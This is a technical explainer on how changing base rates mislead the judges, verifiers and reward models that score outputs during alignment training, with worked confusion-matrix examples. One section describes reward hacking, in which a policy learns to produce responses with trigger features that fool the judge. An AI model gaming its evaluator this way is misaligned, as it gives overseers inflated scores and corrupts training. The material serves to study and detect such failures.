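# Detecting and correcting label shift in the classifiers used during alignment training

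## The classifiers inside a training loop and why a changed base rate misleads them

In alignment training, developers adjust a pretrained language model to make its answers more helpful, more honest or less harmful. Even a small run produces tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so other programs score them. The model being trained is the policy. An auxiliary classifier is any program that labels or scores the policy's outputs during the run, whether it is a neural network, a prompted language model or a script that checks a sum.

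Developers usually fit or choose the classifier before the run begins and measure its errors then on a labelled sample, the calibration set. Training then changes the outputs. If it works, the share of acceptable answers, called the base rate, rises, and this affects nearly every number that people read off the classifier. For example, when a classifier that errs on 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones accepts an answer, it is right about 32% of the time if the base rate is 5% and 97% of the time if the base rate is 80%, even though its error rates are the same. Statisticians call the pure form of this change label shift, meaning that the mix of good and bad answers changes while the distribution of answers within each class stays the same.

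### One round of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) repeats three steps, as described in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). First, people rate or compare outputs sampled from the current model. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, to imitate those ratings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy (the model being trained) so that its outputs earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

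Most of the computing happens in that last step, which runs in many small batches. In each batch, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's weights. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), InstructGPT, an early recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In the basic recipe, no new human labels are added during the final step, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

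Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human raters with a judge, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate responses. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, the judge is given a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and picks the better response. Its choices become the preference data for training a reward model. Newer methods often skip the reward model. Instead, a judge grades each new response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the grade is used directly as the reward.

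Where a program can check the answer, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The classifier here is a verifier, which marks a response correct or incorrect by rule, by test or by model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
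2. The verifier gives each response a reward, for instance 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the verifier accepts three responses out of eight. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three accepted responses is wrong, it gets the same +1.29 as the two correct ones, because the update uses no other information about correctness.

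### Where the classifier acts

The most visible use of a classifier in a training loop is to supply the reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models against Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes/no question with a probability. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response helps to cause harm. In another condition, they thresholded the same probability at 0.5 to give a reward of 1 or 0. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 8 responses to each of 32 prompts per step, or 76,800 responses in total.

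A classifier can also filter training data before any update. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, the policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the top-ranked responses. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to help build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples for its R1 model.

Some recipes give the classifier a veto, or something close to one. Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model for harm, and the policy has to raise its reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. The Jev study uses a related method, a confidence gate that accepts the cheap judge's verdict if the judge's confidence is at least 0.93. A stronger judge can decide the rest.

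People also use the scores to make decisions. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run of 50 steps with a rubric judge as the reward. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third and then fell. The experimenters scored 81 held-out prompts every five steps and reported the checkpoint from step 25, which scored highest of the ten. The classifier's score was in effect a stopping rule. Scores are also used to report progress. According to *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), ablation studies, capability assessments and release decisions use estimates of how often a model passes tasks or violates policies, and those estimates usually come from a judge.

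### Four kinds of output

Most verifiers are pass/fail judges, which return accept or reject. A graded judge returns a point on a scale, such as the 0-to-4 helpfulness score in the Jev study. Treating a score of 3 or above as good turns a graded judge into a pass/fail judge, with its own rates of false accepts and false rejects.

Attribute classifiers measure one property of a response, such as toxicity, harm or refusal, rather than its overall quality. A refusal, for example, is the right answer to only some prompts. For these classifiers the positive class is often the bad one, so a false positive is a response flagged for a problem it doesn't have. For a judge of acceptability, a false positive is a bad response judged acceptable.

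Pairwise reward models are an unusual case because they have no built-in threshold between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Developers train them on comparisons, with the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ set to $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Base rates become a problem when someone adds a threshold, for example by keeping only responses that score above a cutoff. Comparing responses head-to-head largely avoids this problem because, as Collot and colleagues point out, pairs produce balanced labels by construction.

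### Error rates, and one judge to follow

A hypothetical judge accepts 90% of acceptable responses and 10% of unacceptable ones, and 30% of responses are acceptable at the start of the run. Out of 1,000 responses, it would accept 270 of the 300 acceptable ones and 70 of the 700 unacceptable ones, and reject the other 660. A table of these counts, with true classes against verdicts, is called a confusion matrix.

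| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Unacceptable | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 0.30. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of acceptable responses that the judge accepts, 270 out of 300. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unacceptable responses that it accepts, 70 out of 700. Medical writers call the TPR "sensitivity" and one minus the FPR "specificity". The TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single row of the table, so changing the number of responses in a row doesn't by itself change either rate.

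Youden's $J$ is $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$, which is 0.8 here. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, the judge accepts good and bad responses at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information about which kind a response is. When $J$ is negative, the judge accepts bad responses at a higher rate than good ones.

A J of 0.8 is good but not unusual. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, when asked to classify 164 labelled pairs as similar or not similar, correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, for a J of about 0.84. Safety judges can be much worse. The better of two judges in a comparison by Collot and colleagues had a J of 0.61.

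Many people who look at a verdict want to know how likely it is to be right, which means reading down the columns of the table. Of the 340 accepted responses, 270 are acceptable, or 79%. Of the 660 rejected ones, 630 are unacceptable, or 95%. Each figure combines counts from both rows, so it depends on the base rate.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also depends on the base rate. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.79 to everything it accepts and 0.05 to everything it rejects. It is then almost perfectly calibrated on this batch. Expected calibration error, a common summary, groups responses by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. Lee, Moon and colleagues found an error of 0.014 for Jev on one set of human-labelled responses, against 0.049 and 0.056 for two open safety classifiers.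 Such figures depend on the mix of responses in the test set as well as on the classifier.

### The same judge at three base rates

Now suppose the judge stays fixed and only the base rate $\pi$, the proportion of acceptable responses, changes. The judge accepts a share $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)$ of all responses, and $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi$ of this share comes from acceptable responses.

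| Base rate | Acceptance rate | Accepted responses that are acceptable | Rejected responses that are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

At a base rate of 0.05, which might describe a batch of very hard prompts, two-thirds of the judge's acceptances are wrong. At 0.81, late in a successful run, its acceptances are nearly always right, but a third of the responses it rejects are acceptable. The judge's overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so someone who monitors only accuracy would miss these changes.

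An acceptance from this judge multiplies the odds that a response is acceptable by TPR/FPR, which is 9, whatever the starting odds. Starting odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, or 79%, and starting odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, or 32%. Interpreting a verdict therefore requires knowing the current base rate. A printed probability already assumes a base rate, so the judge that attached 0.79 to its acceptances at the start of the run would still print 0.79 on the hard prompts, where the right figure is 0.32.

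Collot and colleagues describe a test set in which 8.3% of responses violate a policy. The better of their two judges, as measured by J, catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of harmless responses. Only 32% of its flags are correct. The other judge has a lower J, 0.49, but higher accuracy, 90% compared with 85%, because most responses in the set are harmless and it flags fewer of them.

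The harm from a new base rate depends on how the classifier is used. If it filters training data, the change directly affects the quality of that data. A developer who fine-tunes on the responses accepted by the judge in the running example gets 21% bad examples at a base rate of 0.30 and 68% at 0.05. Late in the run, the rejected responses become the greater concern, because a developer who collects them as examples of what to avoid would be training against many acceptable ones.

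The judge also understates progress. When the base rate climbs from 0.30 to 0.81, a gain of 51 points, the acceptance rate rises from 0.34 to 0.75, a gain of only 41. Collot and colleagues show that a judge with fixed error rates always multiplies true differences by J, which shrinks them. The scores themselves are also biased. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. For the judge in the running example, the crossover is at 50%. Low sensitivity makes raw scores even less reliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that finds roughly a fifth of the known defect patterns in a production system, and concludes that a near-zero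 defect rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

Classifier errors can make the thresholds in stopping rules and constraints unreachable. If every response were acceptable, the judge in the running example would still accept only 90% of them, so real improvement alone should never trigger a rule that ends training at 95% acceptance. Similarly, a harm classifier with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 10% of the responses from a perfectly harmless policy, which would therefore exceed a 5% limit on harm.

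A changed base rate can also make a confidence gate's threshold unreliable. Lee, Moon and colleagues set theirs at the lowest value where confident verdicts reached 95% accuracy on 100 labelled items. On a larger human-labelled set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe but confidently flagged no harmless ones. When all the confident errors are missed harm, accuracy falls as the share of harmful responses rises. If the gate defers about a fifth of responses whatever the mix, confident verdicts would be roughly 99% accurate where one response in ten is harmful and 93% accurate where half are.

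A change in the base rate alone probably disturbs the reward less than it disturbs the classifier's other jobs, at least for pass/fail rewards under GRPO. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward. For the running judge, this gap is about 1.7 at a base rate of 0.30 and 1.8 at 0.81. Single updates can still be badly wrong (at 0.81, each rejected response gets an advantage of about −1.7, and a third of those responses are acceptable), but on average the updates favor good responses. In their model, as long as J stays above zero, training with a noisy verifier reaches the same result as training with a perfect one, but takes longer. They add that both error rates may drift during training, in which case J gives the direction only at the moment it is measured.

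### From diagnostic tests to label shift

Doctors faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A doctor who knows that a test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people still cannot tell a patient with a positive result how likely the disease is without knowing how common it is among similar patients. Youden proposed the index J in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same relation, with a language model in place of the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recounts how epidemiologists learned to distrust the formula in some conditions.

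Machine learning researchers approached the problem through the classifier and called it a shift in prior probability. The prior is the base rate a classifier learns from its training data. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a procedure for adjusting a classifier's probabilities to a new prior. Lipton, Wang and Smola applied the idea to modern neural networks in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

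Their opening example is a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Since the detector is the same, the patient population must have changed. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a detector trained when pneumonia was rare should favor "healthy" when an image is ambiguous.

### Three ways the outputs can change

A classifier's inputs can change in ways other than their base rate. Let $x$ be the features of a response that the classifier can detect, and let $y$ be the response's true label. Let $p$ be the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ when the developer measured the classifier, and $q$ their joint distribution now.

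Under label shift, the base rate changes and the responses within each class do not:

$$q(y) \neq p(y), \qquad q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y).$$

A policy might refuse 30% of dangerous requests at the start of a run and 81% later. If the new refusals resemble the old refusals, and the remaining harmful answers resemble the old harmful answers, only the proportion of refusals has changed. Lipton and colleagues give a one-line proof that the classifier's error rates then stay the same. The classifier's verdict depends on the label only through the response, so if each class contains the same kinds of response as before, the classifier accepts the same share of each class. This is why the table of three base rates could keep 0.9 and 0.1 fixed from row to row.

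Under covariate shift, the responses change and the labelling does not:

$$q(x) \neq p(x), \qquad q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x).$$

When a developer adds long programming tasks to a training set of short chat questions, annotators would still judge any particular response as before. But the judge's error rates can change, because each class now contains more long code responses, which the judge may assess less accurately. The base rate can change at the same time, so a changed base rate does not by itself prove label shift.

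Under concept shift, the same response gets a different label:

$$q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x).$$

Concept shift occurs when the labelling rule itself changes. For example, a developer might hire stricter annotators or rewrite the rubric so that medical advice without a warning about drug interactions becomes unacceptable. The same answer can then pass one week and fail the next. A change in $q(y \mid x)$ doesn't by itself establish concept shift, because label shift can alter it too. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence in an epidemic. If the policy's outputs stay the same while the rubric changes, no statistic computed from the outputs and the old judge's scores can reveal the change.

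A policy can adapt to the judge in its training loop, whereas the bacteria that cause pneumonia do not adapt to the X-ray detector. Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, including exploitable false positives, which are unacceptable responses that the judge mistakenly accepts and the policy can learn to produce. As these become more common, the unacceptable responses stop resembling the ones in the calibration set, and the false-positive rate of 0.1 becomes outdated along with the base rate.

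## Deciding which kind of change training has produced

In the running example, the judge's error rates stay the same only if training changes nothing but how often each class of response appears. Whether that happens depends mostly on what the reward favors. A reward that tracks true acceptability can leave the error rates unchanged, but one computed from the judge's own verdicts changes them, even if the policy never learns to cheat.

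### Label shift as a reweighting

Training makes some responses more common and others rarer. The ratio $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ is the factor by which the frequency of response $x$ with label $y$ has changed since the developer measured the classifier. Under label shift, this factor depends on the true label alone:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If the base rate rises from 0.30 to 0.81, $w$ is 2.7 for acceptable responses and 0.27 for unacceptable ones. Label shift requires every acceptable response, terse or long, to become 2.7 times as common, including the 10% that the judge wrongly rejects. Under covariate shift, the factor can differ from one response to the next, but it depends only on $x$.

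Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, models a change in the data as an exponential tilt, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of features and then rescales the total to 1. The tilt gives label shift if the features depend only on the label, covariate shift if they depend only on the input, and a change that is neither if they combine the two. Choi also points out that different tilts can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, in which case no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them.

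### Does the label cause the text?

The usual way to choose between label shift and covariate shift is to ask whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that a causal mechanism normally does not depend on how often its causes occur. A disease produces the same symptoms in an epidemic as in an ordinary month, so its spread changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$, which is label shift. Their example is a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. If the input causes the label instead, the same reasoning implies that $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed when $p(x)$ changes, which is covariate shift.

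Responses seem to fit covariate shift. The policy writes a text, and then a rubric, a unit test or an annotator labels it based on its content. A developer who applies label-shift methods to a training run would therefore seem to be wrongly assuming that the label determines the text. Refusals are a partial exception, because once the opening words decline a request, the rest of the text tends to follow from them.

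But the causal argument relies on what Schölkopf and colleagues call "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it". A training loop differs because it computes the label, or an estimate of it, and uses the result to make some texts more common. Each response's text determines its label, which then influences what the policy writes later.

Covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the label is a fixed function of the text. Suppose $y = g(x)$, where $x$ is the full text and $g$ might be a test suite that passes or fails each program. Then $p(y \mid x)$ is 1 for one label and 0 for the other, however often the policy writes $x$, so covariate shift holds for any change in the policy as long as $g$ stays the same. Label shift holds too if training multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on $g(x)$, because the texts within each class then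 keep their relative proportions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes this overlap and says label-shift methods are often the better choice there, since labels are much simpler objects than inputs. For deterministic labels, then, covariate shift means only that the labelling rule has not changed, and testing for label shift means checking whether all texts in a class get the same factor.

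The judge's probabilities still go out of date, because the judge responds to only some features of the text, and those features don't fully determine the label. Some responses with the features of a sound proof are wrong, and the share that are wrong falls as the base rate of correct proofs rises, even though no text's label has changed.

Disagreement between annotators is a more serious complication. Suppose the developer assigns annotators at random, and a response would pass with one annotator and fail with another. Training can make this response more or less common, but it cannot favor the copies assigned to the lenient annotator, so the frequencies of passing and failing copies change by the same factor. Label shift requires a different factor for each label, so it cannot hold exactly, although the violation is small if few responses are this ambiguous. A fixed rule for settling disagreements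 makes the label a function of the text again.

### What the reward reweights

RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

For a given prompt, $p$ is now the distribution of responses from the starting model (the reference policy) and $q$ is the distribution after training. The reward is $r$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over responses from $q$. Exactly one distribution maximizes this objective:

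$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It applies equally to human preferences and to verifiers, since, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, RLHF and RLVR differ here only in the source of the reward.

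Dividing both sides by $p(x)$ gives the reweighting factor, $\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$. This is an exponential tilt whose only feature is the reward, so any two responses to the same prompt with the same reward get the same factor. The kind of shift training should produce therefore depends on what the reward is a function of.

The three idealized cases below assume that training reaches this optimum and that the calibration set came from the reference policy. In each, $1/\beta = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so training multiplies the probability of a response with reward 1, relative to one with reward 0, by ten.

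### Case A: the reward follows the true label

Suppose a perfect verifier gives 1 to every acceptable response and 0 to every other, while the judge from the running example merely watches. The odds that a response is acceptable go from 3 to 7 to 30 to 7, which is a base rate of 0.81. In general, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives for pass/fail rewards, a base rate of $\pi$ becomes

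$$\frac{\pi e^{1/\beta}}{1 - \pi + \pi e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The change is label shift in the strict sense because responses within each class keep their relative probabilities. The judge therefore still accepts 90% of acceptable responses and 10% of unacceptable ones.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the ideal policy after each round of GRPO is again the reference policy with one factor for successes and another for failures. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, so it multiplies the odds of success by a different factor, about $\exp(1/(\beta\sigma))$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under the previous round's policy. Mroueh also proves that if the success rate converges, its limit is higher than the reference policy's success rate.

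A flawed judge can also produce case A if its errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, calls an error random if, given the true label, it is independent of the prompt and the response, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. With random errors, every acceptable response earns 0.9 on average and every unacceptable one 0.1. The difference is $J = 0.8$, so training multiplies the odds by $10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$ instead of 10, and the base rate reaches 0.73. The result by Rad and colleagues that any positive $J$ is enough for learning also assumes random errors.

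### Case B: the reward follows the judge's verdict

Most judges do not err at random. A judge that runs without sampling noise gives the same text the same verdict every time, so each of its mistakes belongs to a particular response. If its verdict is the reward, every accepted response becomes ten times as common relative to the rejected ones, whether or not it deserved acceptance. Applied to the original 1,000 responses, this gives the following weights:

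| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 270 × 10 = 2,700 | 30 | 2,730 |
| Unacceptable | 70 × 10 = 700 | 630 | 1,330 |
| Total | 3,400 | 660 | 4,060 |

The base rate is 2,730 out of 4,060, or 0.67, compared with 0.81 in case A. The true-positive rate has risen from 0.90 to 0.99 because acceptable responses that the judge rejects have become rare. The false-positive rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.53. Youden's J has fallen from 0.80 to 0.46, although the judge gives every text the same verdict as before.

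In case B, the probability of the label given the verdict stays fixed. As at the start, 79% of the accepted responses and 5% of the rejected ones are acceptable. Adjusting these figures for the new base rate, which would be right in case A, would make them less accurate here.

That 79% is also the upper limit on the base rate, which approaches 0.79 as $\beta$ shrinks and the policy moves towards producing only accepted responses. The true and false positive rates both approach 1, so J approaches 0. In case A, by contrast, the base rate can approach 1.

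A similar effect in medicine is called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors perform the definitive test only on patients whose first test was positive, they will overestimate the first test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity. Case B also selects on a positive result, but there the selection changes the population itself, so the new error rates are correct for the new policy.

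### Case C: the policy finds exploitable false positives

In case B, good and bad acceptances grow by the same factor. Exploitable false positives can grow much faster. The feature that fools the judge (the trigger) may be trivial. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

Suppose that one of the 70 false positives contains a phrase that the judge scores 3, while the other accepted responses score 1 and the rejected ones score 0. The tenfold factor applies three times to that response, so its weight is 1,000. Acceptable responses make up 2,730 of the total weight of 5,050, so the base rate is 0.54.

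| | Start | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Accepted responses that are acceptable | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Training has changed both the judge's error rates and the probability that an accepted response is acceptable. The acceptance rate is also highest where the base rate of acceptable responses has improved least. More optimization makes this much worse. With half the penalty, training upweights ordinary accepted responses by a factor of 100 and the exploit by a factor of one million. The judge then accepts 99.9% of responses, but less than 3% of those are acceptable.

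With a pass/fail reward, the formula cannot produce case C, since every accepted response earns the same reward. An exploit that displaces correct answers must then do so for another reason, probably because it is easier to learn. In controlled arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi describe, the damage depended on the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage (roughly, the extra reward it brought). The policy did not exploit a trigger that fooled the verifier only half the time.

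A calibration set gives little protection against rare exploits. If an exploit appears in one of every 100,000 responses from the reference policy, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it.

### Numbers that look the same in different cases

Suppose the developer sees only that the acceptance rate has risen from 0.34 to 0.75. If this is label shift, as in case A, the base rate is now 0.81. If training has instead reweighted accepted responses 5.8-fold, as in case B, the base rate is 0.61. A developer who assumed label shift in case B would overestimate the base rate by 20 percentage points and could not detect the error from the acceptance rate alone.

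The total distance from the reference policy is no better as a guide. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits this distance into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Bern}(\pi_p) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\pi_q)) + \pi_p\,\mathrm{KL}(p^+ \,\|\, q^+) + (1-\pi_p)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^- \,\|\, q^-).$$

Here $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ are the base rates before and after training, $\mathrm{Bern}$ is a coin flip with the given probability, and the plus and minus signs mark the distributions within the acceptable and unacceptable classes. The paper defines the classes by the verifier's verdict, but the identity holds for any division into two classes. Under pure label shift, the last two terms are zero.

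In the running example, the total is 0.62 in both case A and case B. In case A, all of it comes from the base rate. In case B, only 0.29 does, and most of the remainder comes from changes among unacceptable responses, where the false-positive rate changed. Computing this split requires true labels, but computing the total does not.

The paper's proposed method, CoKL, penalizes only changes within the correct class. If the verifier were accurate, this should keep another judge's true-positive rate roughly steady while allowing its false-positive rate to change.

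Whether error rates stay fixed also depends on the judge. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates as the first but is not used in training, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's among responses with the same true label. In Case B, the second judge's error rates stay at 0.90 and 0.10, because training selected on the first judge's verdicts, which are independent of the second's given the true label. The second judge would accept 64% of the new responses, against 84% for the first. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If the second judge came from a similar model, its error rates would probably shift in the same direction as the first judge's, but by less.

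### Pooling prompts

Everything so far concerns a single prompt, or prompts that behave alike. Real training runs mix easy and hard prompts, and this mixture can violate the label shift assumption even when the reward follows the true label perfectly.

Take two equally common types of prompt. On easy prompts, 60% of responses are acceptable and the judge recognizes 95% of those. On hard prompts, 10% are acceptable and the judge recognizes 60% of those. The pooled true-positive rate is

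$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.6 + 0.1} = 0.90.$$

Training now multiplies the odds of an acceptable response by ten on every prompt. The base rate rises to 0.94 on easy prompts and to 0.53 on hard ones, and the pooled true-positive rate becomes

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.95 + 0.53 \times 0.6}{0.94 + 0.53} = 0.82.$$

The judge is as good on each type of prompt as it was before. But hard prompts now supply 36% of the acceptable responses, up from 14%, and the judge often misses those responses. The rescaling constant $Z$ in the density ratio differs between prompts. Acceptable responses become 1.6 times as common for easy prompts and 5.3 times as common for hard ones, so the factor depends on more than the label.

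GRPO would probably widen this gap, because its factor depends on each prompt's success rate. By Mroueh's formula with $\beta = 1$, the first round multiplies the odds by about 7.7 on the easy prompts and 28 on the hard ones. The pooled true-positive rate would then fall to 0.79.

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that we cannot expect a classifier's measured performance to carry over to new class proportions if the classes contain causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. In medicine, this is called the spectrum effect. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. The medical pattern does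 not hold in the example above, where sensitivity falls as the base rate rises, because the direction of the change depends on which subgroup grows.

The obvious remedy is to measure error rates separately for each type of prompt and assume label shift only within a type. This requires more labels, and the types have to capture the differences between prompts that affect the judge's error rates. If those rates are the same on every prompt, pooling the types does no harm.

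### Pairs of responses

If the developer of a pairwise reward model samples both responses from the same policy and randomizes their order, the first response wins half the time, ties aside, however good the policy is. Changes in the policy's quality therefore don't shift the balance of the labels.

The pairs themselves still change. The logistic formula for preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry model, depends on the difference between the two responses' true rewards, and training changes how large these differences, or margins, tend to be. (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the change as covariate shift, since the preference rule cancels out of their density ratio.)

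Suppose that acceptable responses all have a true reward 2 points above unacceptable ones. When the base rate of acceptable responses is 0.30, 42% of pairs contain one of each, and annotators prefer the acceptable response in 88% of these. The other 58% of pairs are tied in quality, so annotators choose at random. Even a perfect reward model would therefore agree with annotators on only 66% of all pairs. At a base rate of 0.81, only 31% of pairs are mixed, and the best possible agreement falls to 62%. At 0.95, it falls to 54%. A developer who watches only this accuracy might conclude that the reward model has deteriorated, even though the drop comes from the larger share of tied pairs.

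Comparisons again have a base rate that can shift if the order of the two responses carries information. When people compare the current policy with a fixed baseline and always list the current policy first, the share of comparisons won by the first response is the policy's win rate, which training is meant to raise. Allowing "tie" as a third answer has a similar effect, because the share of ties can rise or fall.

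### How far real runs are from the formula

The optimum is where training would end if it could reach any distribution and had unlimited time. Mroueh's own experiment suggests that actual training can end far from it. Mroueh trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using correctness as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$. The model's success rate on held-out questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that value of $\beta$, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which would bring the success rate close to 100% on any question that the starting model solves even once in a million attempts.

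So a typical run probably stops well short of the optimum, and it may not change all responses in a class equally. An update that favors one correct solution also affects similar texts, including wrong ones. Mroueh's analysis also leaves out clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing a response's probability. Some recipes drop the KL penalty. As Dymetman notes, every policy that always succeeds then gets the same maximum score under a pass/fail reward, whether it keeps the full variety of correct answers or repeats a single one.

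Dymetman argues that a weak penalty can cause problems too, because a language model may be unable to represent the ideal reweighting. In the demonstration, the verifier accepts 9 of the 27 possible three-symbol sequences, and the policy is too simple to keep all nine in the right proportions. The trained policy puts 97% of its probability on three of the nine at $\beta = 0.2$ and on only one at $\beta = 0.1$. A language model that collapsed in this way would break label shift even with a perfect reward. If a policy always answers a prompt with the same acceptable response, a judge with fixed verdicts has a true-positive rate of either 1 or 0 on that prompt.

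## What has been measured in real training loops

Real runs stop well short of the ideal reweighting, so cases A, B and C might not occur in practice. A developer can check using true labels for the policy's outputs at two points in a run. If the error rates stay the same while the base rate rises, that suggests case A, in which the reward follows the true label. If both rates rise towards 1, either the reward is following the judge's verdict (case B) or the policy has found exploitable false positives (case C). Only case C can lower the base rate.

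Few experimenters publish the figures needed for this check. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all the verifier error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs. Evidence from training loops is mostly indirect, such as a reward that keeps rising after true performance has stopped improving.

### Reward models away from their training data

In an early study of reward models, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model without training a policy. They took pairs of summaries that people had compared and randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the text, raising the probability of damage in steps. The reward model's accuracy (the share of pairs in which it scored the preferred summary higher) fell as the damage increased, and fell further when they damaged the summaries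 than when they damaged the prompts.

The reward model was overconfident on lightly damaged summaries because its accuracy dropped faster than its confidence. On heavily damaged summaries, its confidence dropped too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. Better calibration doesn't show that the reward model was still accurate, since a model that picks at random with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

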